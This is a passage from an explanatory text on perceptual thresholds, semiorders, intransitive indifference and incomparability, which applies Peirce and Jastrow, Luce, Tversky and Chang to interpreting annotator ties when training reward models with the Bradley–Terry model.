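In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds is the reward gap. The formula gives an average confidence of zero only when p is 50%, yet both men marked 0 in more than half of their trials. Peirce and Jastrow inferred that a faint feeling of difference was present and that the subject often overlooked it. They defined a 0 as the absence of any preference that the subject *noticed* while attending as closely as he conveniently could.

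The experiment has several weaknesses. Its only two subjects were the experimenters themselves, who hoped to discredit the threshold. Jastrow improved with practice, so his results fit no single theoretical curve and the experimenters had to divide them into four periods. In the later periods he also habitually remembered how many trials of each kind a set contained and answered accordingly. This made his totals suspiciously regular, although it would not help a pure guesser who never learned which answers were right.

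The zero-confidence figures also combine three weights, so if Peirce had a cut-off between 15 g and 30 g, he could have guessed at the smallest weight and still scored above 50% overall. However, Peirce and Jastrow report that the errors at each weight followed the bell curve closely, and Jastrow's finer series went down to 5 g on a kilogram. They would have missed a cut-off below that level. Jastrow also ran about a thousand trials on brightness with a photometer, and they took the results to support the same conclusion.

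Cristalli and Jackson rebuilt the apparatus around a 1912 postal scale and recorded 600 trials on themselves. Their accuracy rose gradually with the extra weight and was above 50% even at 15 g. They also did better than chance when they felt they were guessing. They ran only 200 trials at each weight and did not test whether the 15 g result was statistically significant, so their replication adds little to the original numbers.

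### Signal detection theory

In the 1950s, psychologists developed the idea of noisy but continuous judgment into *signal detection theory*. Suppose someone compares a 100 g standard with a second weight of either 100 g or 104 g, and says whether the second is heavier. If the felt difference scatters around the true difference with a standard deviation of 5.9 g, the felt differences from equal pairs form a bell curve centred on 0 g and those from unequal pairs form one centred on 4 g. The curves overlap so much that a felt difference of 3 g could easily come from either kind of pair.

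The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, measures the person's *sensitivity*, written d′. Here it is 4 / 5.9, or about 0.67. The person also needs a *criterion*, the felt difference above which they say "heavier". With a criterion of 2 g, they say it for 63% of the unequal pairs and, wrongly, for 37% of the equal ones. With a criterion of 8 g, the figures fall to 25% and 9%, but d′ is still 0.67.

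False reports of a difference make a cut-off hard to defend. Noise in the nervous system sometimes produces a feeling of difference when there is none, so such a feeling can accompany any real difference, however small. A tiny difference only makes the feeling slightly more likely to be in the right direction.

When people may answer "equal", they need a criterion on each side of zero. With criteria at 4 g in either direction, our person will answer "equal" for 41% of the pairs that differ by 4 g. If the experimenter insists on a choice for the pairs called equal, the person will be right 61% of the time, because even weak impressions are right more often than not. Peirce was right 62% of the time when he reported zero confidence. A statistical model that breaks ties at random would lose this information. The number of ties depends on the criteria as well as on sensitivity, so it does not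 measure how finely someone discriminates.

### The reply of threshold theorists

The traditional *high-threshold* theory holds that a stimulus either crosses a threshold or leaves no trace, and that noise alone never crosses it. A person who misses the stimulus can therefore only guess. In one test, observers look for a signal in one of four places, and those who choose wrongly get a second try. Guessing would find the signal one time in three on the second try, but observers do better, which suggests that the signal left some trace even when they missed it. *The psychophysics of visual search* describes high-threshold theory as "largely discredited" for simple detection and discrimination, although researchers still use it to explain how people search a scene. Some researchers who study recognition memory also defend it.

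In 1963 Duncan Luce, who had earlier examined Fechner's mathematics, proposed a threshold that survives these tests. In his *low-threshold* model, noise sometimes crosses the threshold too. The person knows only whether a stimulus has crossed it, and nothing about by how much. Applied to two weights, the model has the person pick the one that crosses if only one does, and guess if both or neither do. Write q₁ for the chance that the heavier weight crosses and q₂ for the chance that the lighter one does. The probability of a correct choice is

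P(correct) = q₁(1 − q₂) + ½[q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)] = ½ + ½(q₁ − q₂)

If q₁ is 0.6 and q₂ is 0.2, the person is right 70% of the time. Any extra weight that even slightly raises the chance of crossing the threshold puts accuracy above 50%. A score above chance therefore rules out a cut-off in the difference between the weights, but not a threshold inside the person's head.

Luce's model and signal detection theory are hard to tell apart in yes-or-no experiments. As a person becomes more willing to say yes, correct reports and false alarms increase together. Luce's model predicts that a plot of one against the other will form two straight lines that meet at a corner, while signal detection theory predicts a smooth curve. With ordinary amounts of data, the two shapes look much alike.

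Confidence ratings offer a sharper test. In the example above, both weights or neither cross the threshold on 44% of trials. If people reported zero confidence on exactly those trials, they would be right on half of them, which does not match Peirce's 62% or Jastrow's 70%. A threshold theorist can reply that people rate their confidence inconsistently and sometimes say 0 when only one weight has crossed. That may be true, but it weakens the case for reading ties as differences below a threshold, because some ties would come from trials where only one weight had crossed.

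### Fifty dots against fifty-one

Peirce and Jastrow had two subjects, whereas Sanford and Halberda (2023), in *Successful Discrimination of Tiny Numerical Differences*, studied a similar question with more than 400 psychology students, who judged online which of two clouds of dots contained more. Half saw the clouds one after the other, for a second each, and half saw them side by side for a second. After easy practice comparisons, everyone judged each of four hard comparisons 56 times: 20 dots against 21, 30 against 31, 40 against 41 and 50 against 51. Some researchers had put the finest ratio adults could discriminate at about 7 to 8.

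The 410 participants whose data the researchers kept were right 51.3% of the time when comparing 50 with 51, a small but statistically clear advantage over chance. Individual scores varied about as much as expected if everyone had the same slight advantage, so there is no sign that a few very perceptive people produced the result. Participants who saw the clouds one after the other scored 52.0%, while those who saw them side by side scored 50.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The researchers suggest that the side-by-side group may have done worse because it had only half the viewing time.

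They also compared a signal detection model with no cut-off to a "Give Up" model, in which people guess at random below some ratio. The signal detection model scored better for 398 of the 410 participants, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring method penalises the Give Up model for its extra parameter. When the researchers fitted everyone's answers together, the two curves almost coincided, and the best-fitting cut-off was at 250 versus 251 dots. The study therefore gives good evidence against a cut-off at 7 versus 8, but little evidence about one finer than 50 versus 51.

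There is an effect, but it is smaller than the fitted signal detection curve predicts. With the values that Sanford and Halberda report for the curve, participants should have scored about 52.8% on the hardest comparison. They scored 51.3%, and the gap is larger than chance variation would explain. The Give Up model also predicts too high a score, at 52.3%. Some participants may have stopped trying on some of the trials that felt impossible, which would pull the average towards 50% even if there were no limit on what they could perceive.

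### Why small studies find a cut-off

An advantage of 1.3 percentage points is easy to miss. The table shows how many independent trials an experiment needs for an 80% chance of distinguishing a given accuracy from guessing, with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level.

| True accuracy | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 29 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51.3% | 11,600 |
| 50.08% | about 3 million |

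Halving the advantage over chance roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. The dot experiment had 22,960 trials comparing 50 dots with 51, which was enough to detect the difference. An experiment with 20 people and 30 trials each would detect a true accuracy of 51.3% only about one time in ten. Otherwise, the researchers would find "no significant difference from chance" and might report that they had found the limit of perception. Sanford and Halberda suspect that this happened in earlier work on infants and animals, including a well-known study which concluded that six-month-olds need a ratio of two to one to notice a difference.

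An accuracy of 51.3% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.05. To detect that gap between two egg answers, a developer would need about 11,600 independent judgments of the same pair. Experimenters can combine trials on many different clouds of dots because they know which cloud has more dots. Chatbot answers have no answer key, so if a developer combined judgments of many pairs, small advantages in opposite directions would cancel out. Failing to find a preference in a few judgments is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

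### Belief in a cut-off

Most people nevertheless think there is a cut-off. Sanford and Halberda (2023), in *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law*, surveyed 37 psychology students and 100 online workers. Depending on the question, between 72.5% and 94.4% agreed that differences eventually become too small to tell apart. Respondents also imagined holding two bags of 3,000 grains of sand, blindfolded, while somebody added or removed a single grain. All of the students and about 97% of the online workers said they would be completely guessing. On average, they thought they would need a change of more than 400 grains to feel it, even with answers above 1,000 excluded.

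According to signal detection theory, people would identify the heavier bag about 50.08% of the time. Sanford and Halberda estimate that showing this would take on the order of 100,000 trials, but the calculation behind the table above gives about three million. For any practical purpose, the respondents were right to call it guessing. The survey also gave them only two options, "50%" and "above 50%", so someone who expected a tiny advantage may have rounded down to 50%.

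The researchers' explanation is that in everyday life people can sense how confident they are, but they don't keep a record of how often they are right. People often feel unsure which of two bags is heavier, and they almost never repeat the comparison thousands of times and check the results. Similarly, annotators can tell whether they feel a preference, but not whether they would choose one answer more often if they had to choose repeatedly.

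### Three meanings of "threshold"

In the same paper, Sanford and Halberda distinguish three things people may mean by a threshold, each with different implications for an annotator who says the two egg answers seem equal.

A *behavioural* threshold is a difference below which people choose no better than chance. If answer quality had such a threshold, an annotator forced to choose between two answers whose difference fell below it would pick each one half the time. The experiments on pressure and dots count against such a threshold in perception. If quality works the same way, an annotator who values one egg answer slightly more should choose it slightly more often, even while feeling that the choice is arbitrary. This remains an analogy, because the quality of an answer is not a physical quantity.

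A separate, *conscious* threshold is the difference below which people do not notice that they are responding to anything. "They seem equal to me" is most naturally a report about this threshold, and it can be honest even if the person's choices would show a preference. The report also depends on more than the two options. When Jastrow moved from the coarser weights to the finer ones, he became more accurate at judging small differences, yet his share of zero-confidence answers rose from 57% to 93%. Peirce and Jastrow attributed the rise to his no longer having the feeling of a 60 g difference fresh in his mind. Annotators who have just compared a good answer with a terrible one may likewise be quicker to call the next pair equal. Researchers still disagree about whether awareness has a cut-off or fades gradually.

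A difference below the *physiological* threshold is too small for the nervous system to register, such as one hydrogen atom added to a pound weight. No number of forced choices would reveal it. Signal detection theory allows for such a threshold, provided that it is far smaller than an ordinary JND. Annotators can see every letter of the egg answers, but if they skip the last paragraph or don't know enough to recognise a wrong boiling time, the difference similarly has no effect on their choice, however important it is. An annotator may therefore call a safe answer and a dangerous one equal, and we could not infer from the tie how close the answers are in quality.

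Cut-offs in behaviour are more plausible when people sort things into categories. Sanford and Halberda give the example of speech, where listeners often cannot beat chance at telling apart two sounds that native speakers of another language distinguish easily. An annotator who asks only whether each recipe would produce a boiled egg is also sorting into categories. If both recipes would work, a forced choice between them may really be random, even if the annotator could easily tell which is better written.

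## Preferences with a threshold and intransitive indifference

People who are allowed to answer "equal" do so even for differences they could partly detect if forced to choose. The standard economic theory of preference treats these answers as reports of exactly equal value. It gives each option x a number u(x), called its *utility*, so that a person prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, exactly when u(x) > u(y). A person who prefers neither is indifferent, written x ~ y, and the two utilities must be equal. Indifference is therefore *transitive*, meaning that if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z. Economists rely on this when they draw indifference curves, each of which joins all the combinations of goods that a consumer values equally.

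### Luce's cups of coffee

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that the standard theory requires people to discriminate perfectly between utilities, which they cannot do. His example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose we prepare 401 cups. The first contains one cube, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. The person cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and reports indifference between them. Under the standard theory, all 401 cups must then have the same utility, which contradicts the person's preference for the first cup over the last. The economist W. E. Armstrong had already argued in 1939 that indifference is not transitive, because people discriminate imperfectly.

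"Indifferent" can mean that a person values two options exactly equally, or that they cannot tell which is better. Economists use "intransitive indifference" for the second meaning because, unlike equality, it is not transitive. From here on, x ~ y means only that the person prefers neither option to the other.

Peirce and Jastrow's results suggest that someone forced to choose between neighbouring cups thousands of times would pick the less sweet one slightly more than half the time. The standard theory would still fail, because the same person would call the cups equal if allowed to.

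### Semiorders

Luce's solution was to add a threshold. In a *semiorder*, a person prefers x to y only if the difference in utility exceeds a fixed amount δ:

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ

x ~ y exactly when |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ δ

Suppose three answers about eggs, A, B and C, have utilities 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the threshold δ is 1. A and B differ by 0.6, as do B and C, so an annotator records a tie for each pair. A and C differ by 1.2, so the annotator prefers C to A, which shows that indifference need not be transitive.

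Nobody can observe utilities directly, so it helps to know which patterns of preferences and ties a threshold of this kind can produce. Three axioms describe these patterns. Horan (2018), in *Threshold Luce Rules*, credits this version of the axioms to Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, who simplified Luce's list in 1958.

- No option is preferred to itself: x ≻ x never holds.
- If x ≻ w and y ≻ z, then x ≻ z or y ≻ w.
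- If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then for every option w, x ≻ w or w ≻ z.

For the second axiom, suppose an annotator can tell that answer x is better than w, and that y is better than z. If w is at least as good as z, then x is noticeably better than z. Otherwise z is better than w, so y is noticeably better than w. The third axiom concerns a chain of two noticeable improvements. The best option in the chain is more than 2δ above the worst, so no other option can lie within δ of both.

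Every semiorder satisfies these axioms. Scott and Suppes proved the converse for any finite set of options. If a person's preferences satisfy all three axioms, some utility function and threshold reproduce them exactly. A researcher can therefore test for a threshold using only preferences and ties. With three options, the standard theory allows 13 patterns and a semiorder allows 19. The six extra patterns each have one preference and two ties, as in the egg example, and differ only in which options take the roles of A, B and C.

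The axioms do not determine the size of δ. Utilities of 0, 60 and 120 with a threshold of 100 produce the same answers as the original numbers, and so do utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1.1 with a threshold of 1. But with a long series of options, we can measure utility differences in units of δ. Suppose the coffee drinker notices a difference only between cups that are at least 60 places apart. Cups 0, 60, 120 and so on up to 360 form six noticeable steps, so the utilities of cups 0 and 400 differ by more than 6δ. We can also get from cup 0 to cup 400 in seven unnoticeable steps of at most 59 places, so the difference is at most 7δ.

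Economists who use the threshold as a unit of welfare are applying Fechner's count of just-noticeable steps to preference. Their measure has the same weakness as his, because people's choices don't show whether every step is the same size. Luce's theory allows the just-noticeable change in utility to depend on the level of utility, but under his conditions this produces no patterns of preference and indifference that a constant threshold could not. A constant threshold δ is therefore a convenient choice of scale. A person would give the same answers if noticing the difference between very sweet cups of coffee took twice as much utility as noticing it between bitter ones.

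### Thresholds that differ between options

A fixed threshold also assumes that all options are equally easy to judge. Thurstone's handwriting specimens, some of them more ambiguous than others, already cast doubt on this. In an *interval order*, each option has its own threshold:

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ(y)

We can picture each option y as an interval from u(y) to u(y) + δ(y). A person prefers x to y when x's interval lies entirely above y's. These preferences form an interval order, which is a semiorder if all the intervals have the same length.

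Suppose three plainly written egg answers have utilities of 0, 1.2 and 2.4, each with a threshold of 1. The annotator prefers the third to the second and the second to the first. A fourth answer, with a utility of 0.5 and a threshold of 3, explains the cooking time with a heat-transfer equation that the annotator can't follow. A plain answer would need a utility above 3.5 to be noticeably better than the technical one, and none has that. The technical answer isn't noticeably better than any of the plain ones either, so it ties with all three. The third semiorder axiom rules this out, because under it nothing can tie with both ends of a chain of two preferences. Interval orders keep the first two axioms and drop the third.

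If two plain answers each tie with the same technical answer under a fixed threshold δ, the plain answers are within 2δ of each other. If the threshold varies, the ties may show only that the technical answer is hard to judge, and the plain answers could be far apart.

### How a threshold can produce a cycle

Strict preference in a semiorder is transitive, even though indifference can be intransitive. If u(x) > u(y) + δ and u(y) > u(z) + δ, then u(x) > u(z) + 2δ, so the person also prefers x to z. A threshold on overall value therefore never makes someone prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, although a threshold on a single attribute can.

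In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) imagined an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than ε, the employer picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer treats them as equally intelligent and picks the more experienced one. Tversky called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder* and applied it to three applicants.

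| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

Applicants x and y differ by only ε in intelligence, so the employer picks x, who has more experience. The employer picks y over z for the same reason. But z is 2ε more intelligent than x, so the employer picks z over x, and the preferences form a cycle.

An annotator told to judge accuracy first and use clarity only to break ties may also prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the annotator misses small differences in accuracy, each of these verdicts is reasonable, but no set of scores can reproduce all three. A reward model that gives each answer one number must score one answer at least as high as the other two, even though each answer lost one comparison.

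Tversky tested the rule with gambles that paid a prize with a certain probability and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose the one with the better chance of winning. In a preliminary session with 18 Harvard undergraduates, eight roughly followed this pattern. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in total, without the option of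 answering "equal".

The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students violated *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that someone who chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time each also chooses x over z at least half the time. The violations were statistically significant for five. Tversky could reject the lexicographic semiorder for only one student. Another student described this rule almost exactly in an interview afterwards, but doubted that it would lead to intransitive choices.

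The pattern became less common when Tversky changed the gambles, as a threshold model predicts. Among 36 other students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, six when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he made the steps in the prize smaller.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. From 36 students, Tversky picked 15 whose initial choices fitted the rule, estimated a threshold for each, and built new profiles around those thresholds. On average, 30.7% of the triples of applicants were intransitive. The lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2%, while the best-fitting model that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9%.

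Tversky selected participants who seemed likely to make intransitive choices. He wanted to know whether he could produce reliable cycles at all, so his percentages do not show how common cycles are in ordinary choices.

The cycles do not prove that there is a sharp cut-off either. Suppose, for the same three applicants with ε = 1, that the employer scores an advantage in intelligence as 1.5 times the square of the difference, and an advantage in experience as the difference itself. Between x and y, y gets 1.5 points for intelligence and x gets 2 for experience, so the employer prefers x. By the same calculation, the employer prefers y to z. Between x and z, z gets 6 points for intelligence and x gets 4 for experience, so the employer prefers z. The preferences form a cycle even though the employer notices every difference. Tversky proved that when people add up advantages in this way over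 three or more attributes, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference.

### The case against the cycles

Choice percentages can also form a cycle when a person's preferences are transitive on every occasion. Suppose someone's mood changes, and on each occasion they are equally likely to rank three options as x, y, z, or as y, z, x, or as z, x, y. They will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x, each with probability two-thirds, which violates weak stochastic transitivity.

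In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober used this idea to reconsider Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies. If every choice comes from some transitive ranking, the percentages must obey a different condition, the *triangle inequality*:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

For up to five options in a forced choice, the choices fit a mixture of rankings if they satisfy every inequality of this form, according to *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, which applied the test to people with brain injuries.

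Tversky's table gives mixed results on this test. For gambles a, c and e, the first student's percentages give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. This exceeds the limit, but with 20 choices per pair the standard error is about 0.17, so chance could easily explain it. For gambles a, d and e, the third student's percentages give 0.60 + 1.00 − 0.25 = 1.35, which exceeds the limit by about 2.4 standard errors. This is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the largest of 20 such sums for this student, and the largest of 20 will often look unusual.

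Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, extended the test to people who could also report indifference between two gambles. They asked whether each person's answers could come from a changing mixture of *weak orders*, which are rankings that allow ties but in which indifference is transitive. Five gambles have 541 possible weak orders. There are ten pairs of gambles and three possible answers for each, so a person's data consist of 20 independent percentages, all of which the mixture must reproduce. Escobedo and Yasmin (2020), in *Facet defining inequalities of weak order polytope*, credit Regenwetter and Davis-Stober with the complete list of inequalities that these percentages must satisfy for five options. One simple condition is

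P(x ~ z) ≥ P(x ~ y) + P(y ~ z) − 1

If someone calls x and y equal 90% of the time, and y and z equal 90% of the time, they must call x and z equal at least 80% of the time.

Regenwetter and Davis-Stober found that people's choices among gambles of Tversky's kind fitted the model. They advised researchers to stop developing new intransitive models and instead explain why preferences look like weak orders. Their result counts against intransitive indifference as well as cycles, because semiorders allow 2,371 patterns for five gambles and the choices fitted a model that uses only the 541 that are weak orders. However, gambles are a poor test of Luce's example, because people can tell a prize of $5.00 from one of $4.75 but can't taste a hundredth of a sugar cube. If the differences in the experiment were large enough to notice, it was unlikely to reveal a threshold.

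The psychologist Birnbaum objected to the method. Regenwetter and his colleagues assume that a person draws a new ranking for every choice. Birnbaum assumes that people keep the same true preferences throughout a block of trials and make random errors, so successive choices are not independent. Under his assumption, someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x in half the blocks, and the reverse in the other half, chooses each option in a pair 50% of the time. These percentages satisfy every triangle inequality, although the person is intransitive in every block. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered that the original data pass an established test of independence, and that Birnbaum's own tests of transitivity have unknown error rates.

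Despite this dispute, Birnbaum agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak. *Risky decision making* lists several studies that tried to repeat Tversky's experiment and did not reproduce his pattern. *Violations of transitive preference*, a later analysis of Tversky's data and four replications, is more favourable to Tversky. For about 20% of participants, a model that adds up advantages and disadvantages fitted significantly better than a threshold model. Most of the participants whose choices strongly supported the additive model also showed strong evidence against transitive models. Some people therefore seem to have cyclic preferences among gambles designed to produce them, but for many of these people a threshold is not the best explanation.

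### Joining the threshold to choice probabilities

A semiorder does not specify how people choose between options they cannot tell apart. In 1959 Luce published a separate theory that covers this case. It gives each option a positive value v, and people choose an option with probability equal to its share of the total value of the available options. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model, with v equal to e raised to the option's score. Horan points out that this theory has the opposite weakness, since it implies that people sometimes choose even a terrible option, however good the alternatives are.

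Horan's *threshold Luce model* combines a semiorder with Luce's 1959 choice rule in two stages. The person first uses the semiorder to eliminate every option that is clearly worse than another available option, then chooses among the rest according to Luce's rule. The same values must underlie both stages, so an option with a higher value in the second stage cannot rank lower in the first.

If we use the utilities of the three egg answers (0, 0.6 and 1.2) as reward scores, v is 1 for A, 1.82 for B and 3.32 for C. With δ = 1 on the score scale, the two models predict the following choices.

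| Available answers | Luce's 1959 model | Threshold Luce model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B 65% | B 65% |
| B and C | C 65% | C 65% |
| A and C | C 77% | C 100% |
| A, B and C | A 16%, B 30%, C 54% | B 35%, C 65% |

In this model, the threshold is the point at which people stop making mistakes. Below it, they still choose the better option more often than not, as they did in the experiments on pressure and dots. The model therefore does not depend on the cut-off in perception that those experiments are evidence against.

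Horan proved that two conditions from Luce's 1959 book characterise the model. The first is Luce's choice axiom in its original form, including a part that later authors often ignored. Under that part, if a person never chooses x over y, removing x does not change how they choose among the remaining options. The second condition is a form of transitivity. If a person chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time, and one of these choices is certain, then they always choose x over z.

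In this model, if everyone prefers C to A, that comparison gives only a lower limit on the gap between them. A researcher can still measure the gap through B. The odds of choosing C over B and B over A are both 1.82 to 1, and multiplying them gives the ratio of C's value to A's, 3.32. If no series of uncertain choices connects two options, the ratio of their values remains unknown.

The model's sharp boundary is hard to reconcile with a smooth psychometric function. With δ = 1, the model predicts that the better of two answers wins 73% of the time when the gap is just below the threshold and 100% of the time when it is just above. A larger δ makes the jump smaller, but a single careless click on a clearly worse answer would still contradict the model, which gives that choice zero probability.

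### Inconsistent shoppers

Economists have also used a threshold to interpret inconsistent purchases. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends $10 on four apples and two pears. Each week, the other basket would have cost only $8. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed utility function can explain both purchases, because each week's choice implies that the other week's basket is worse.

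The economist Sydney Afriat proposed the *critical cost-efficiency index* in 1973 to measure how serious such an inconsistency is. Normally, an economist infers that shoppers prefer what they bought to anything cheaper. To calculate the index, the economist makes this inference only about baskets that cost less than a fraction e of what the shopper spent, and finds the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Here the index is 0.8, since neither rejected basket costs less than $8. A fully consistent shopper has an index of 1.

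In 2020 the economist Paweł Dziewulski showed that this index can be read as a just-noticeable difference. In the example, a shopper who rejects an $8 basket while spending $10 could have bought a version of it with 25% more of everything. Suppose the shopper always notices a 25% improvement. If the rejected basket were at least as good as the chosen one, the larger version would be noticeably better, and the shopper would have bought it. So the chosen basket must be better. The same argument applied to the other week implies that the other basket is better, which is a contradiction. The contradiction disappears if the shopper cannot notice an improvement until it exceeds 25%. An index of 0.8 thus corresponds to a threshold of 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the basket.

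This gives the index a psychological meaning it previously lacked, but the purchases alone do not show that the interpretation is correct. The index would also be 0.8 if the shopper had tired of pears between the two weeks, or had bought the second basket without looking at the prices.

### Semiorders in machine learning

Researchers in machine learning can use Luce's threshold to infer a utility function from a person's answers. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, do so with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any answers, the researcher usually chooses a distribution that favours smooth functions, so that similar options tend to have similar utilities. If the person then prefers x to y, the researcher keeps only functions with u(x) − u(y) > δ, and if the person sees no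 difference, only those with |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ δ. Since the scale of utility is arbitrary, the model divides utilities by δ, which makes the threshold 1.

The paper's example is an imaginary woman, Alice, who compares room temperatures between 10 °C and 25 °C. Her utility has several peaks because she likes different temperatures for exercising, working and relaxing. She answers questions about 19 pairs and cannot tell 15 °C from 19 °C, or 19 °C from 21 °C. From these answers, the model gives a fairly high probability that she likes 20 °C more than 18 °C, although nobody asked her about 18 °C. A version without a threshold, which requires a preference for each of the same 19 pairs, gives no clear result. With the threshold, a preference implies that two utilities differ by at least a certain amount, and a tie implies that they differ by no more than that, so both kinds of answer carry more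 information about the shape of her utility.

Alice's answers follow the threshold rule perfectly, because Benavoli and Azzimonti generated them that way. A real person might say that 20 °C is better than 18 °C in the morning and the reverse in the afternoon. No function satisfies both constraints, so the model would give such data a probability of zero. For people who must choose even when they cannot tell the options apart, the tutorial replaces the hard threshold with a probability of choosing x over y equal to

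Φ((u(x) − u(y)) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and σ measures how noisy the person's choices are. This is Thurstone's model in its simplest form. The parameter σ plays a similar role to δ, since a larger value means that the person needs a larger difference to choose reliably, but the formula gives no probability to a tie.

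## What an answer of "no difference" can mean

A semiorder treats every tie as a difference in utility of at most δ. But at least five situations can produce the same tie:

- The annotator sees no difference. Two recordings of a chatbot's voice differ in speed by 1% and sound the same.
- The annotator sees a difference but doesn't care about it. One egg answer numbers its steps and the other uses bullet points.
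- The annotator can't rank the answers. A user writes that their dog has died. One reply consoles them, and the other explains what to do with the body. The annotator doesn't think either reply is better, but wouldn't call them equally good.
- The annotator hasn't looked hard enough. Two summaries of a tenancy agreement run to several pages each, and one gives the wrong notice period. Someone who skims them will miss the error.
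- Annotators disagree. Fifty people prefer a short egg answer and fifty prefer one that explains the chemistry. Nobody reports a tie, but each answer wins half the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of zero.

A developer who treats all of these as small reward gaps will be right about the recordings and the bullet points, but wrong about the tenancy summaries, where the gap is large and the annotator missed it. For the pooled egg answers, a gap of zero is wrong for all hundred people, since each of them has a clear preference. For the replies about the dog, it isn't clear that any number is right.

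Further checks can distinguish some of these cases. Disagreement that is lost in a pooled share can be seen in the individual records, and an annotator who skimmed may change their verdict when given more time. The developer can test whether someone hears the difference between the recordings by playing one again and asking which it was. These checks don't help in the case of the dog, because the annotator has read both replies carefully, sees how they differ and cares about the difference.

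### The small-improvement test

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem better either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces similar arguments about preferences to the 1950s. Luce published one in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed another in 1974.

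Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, states the argument in general form. Write A+ for a slightly improved version of A.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than A is also better than anything exactly as good as A. A developer could apply the test to the dog replies by adding a pet-bereavement helpline number to the consoling reply. If the annotator prefers the new version to the old one but still can't rank it against the practical reply, the original tie was not between equally good replies. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) treats this insensitivity to small improvements as a defining feature of incomparability.

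A threshold can produce the same result if the improvement is too small. Suppose δ is 1, the consoling reply has a utility of 0 and the practical reply 0.6. Raising the consoling reply to 1.2 makes it noticeably better than it was, but it is still only 0.6 above the practical reply, so the two remain tied. A tie that persists after one noticeable improvement does not rule out a threshold.

An improvement of more than 2δ is enough to break the tie. The tie means that the replies were at most δ apart, so the improved reply must be more than δ above the other. To test this, the developer would improve the consoling reply twice, checking each time that the annotator prefers the new version to the previous one. If the twice-improved reply still ties with the practical one, no fixed threshold can explain the answers. A threshold that varies between options could still explain them if the practical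 reply is unusually hard to judge.

### Surviving ties and uncertainty

Chang considers the objection that people in these cases don't know which option is better. A legal career and a philosophical one are very different, which makes them difficult to compare. Someone who can't tell which is better may still be unable to tell after the lawyer's salary goes up by $1,000.

Thurstone's law shows how this could happen. Two versions of the consoling reply share nearly all their text, so an annotator's impressions of them rise and fall together, while the impression of the practical reply varies independently. Suppose each impression has a standard deviation of 1, and the impressions of the two consoling versions have a correlation of 0.98. Suppose also that the original consoling reply is exactly as good as the practical one, and the new version is better by 0.2. In a forced choice, the annotator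 would prefer the new version to the original 84% of the time, but to the practical reply only 56% of the time. This happens even though all three replies lie on a single scale of value.

Chang answers the objection with a case about your own taste, where ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. Chang contrasts this with adding a grain of sugar too small to taste, where a person may be unable to discern the truth. The coffee and the tea are easy to tell apart, so a perceptual threshold can't explain why neither tastes better.

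The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that your memory of the coffee may fade before you have properly tasted the tea, as had happened to him with whiskeys. Chang replied that the example could instead use two dresses hanging side by side. Annotators also often see both answers at once, but judgments between very different things are still noisy.

Chang's example of a judgment that isn't about one's own taste is a committee comparing two philosophers for a job. After studying their work at length, the members conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang takes this as evidence that neither is better, rather than as a lack of evidence about who is. The reply is more convincing for a joke than for a tenancy summary, because an annotator has some authority over which joke they find funnier but none over what the tenancy agreement says.

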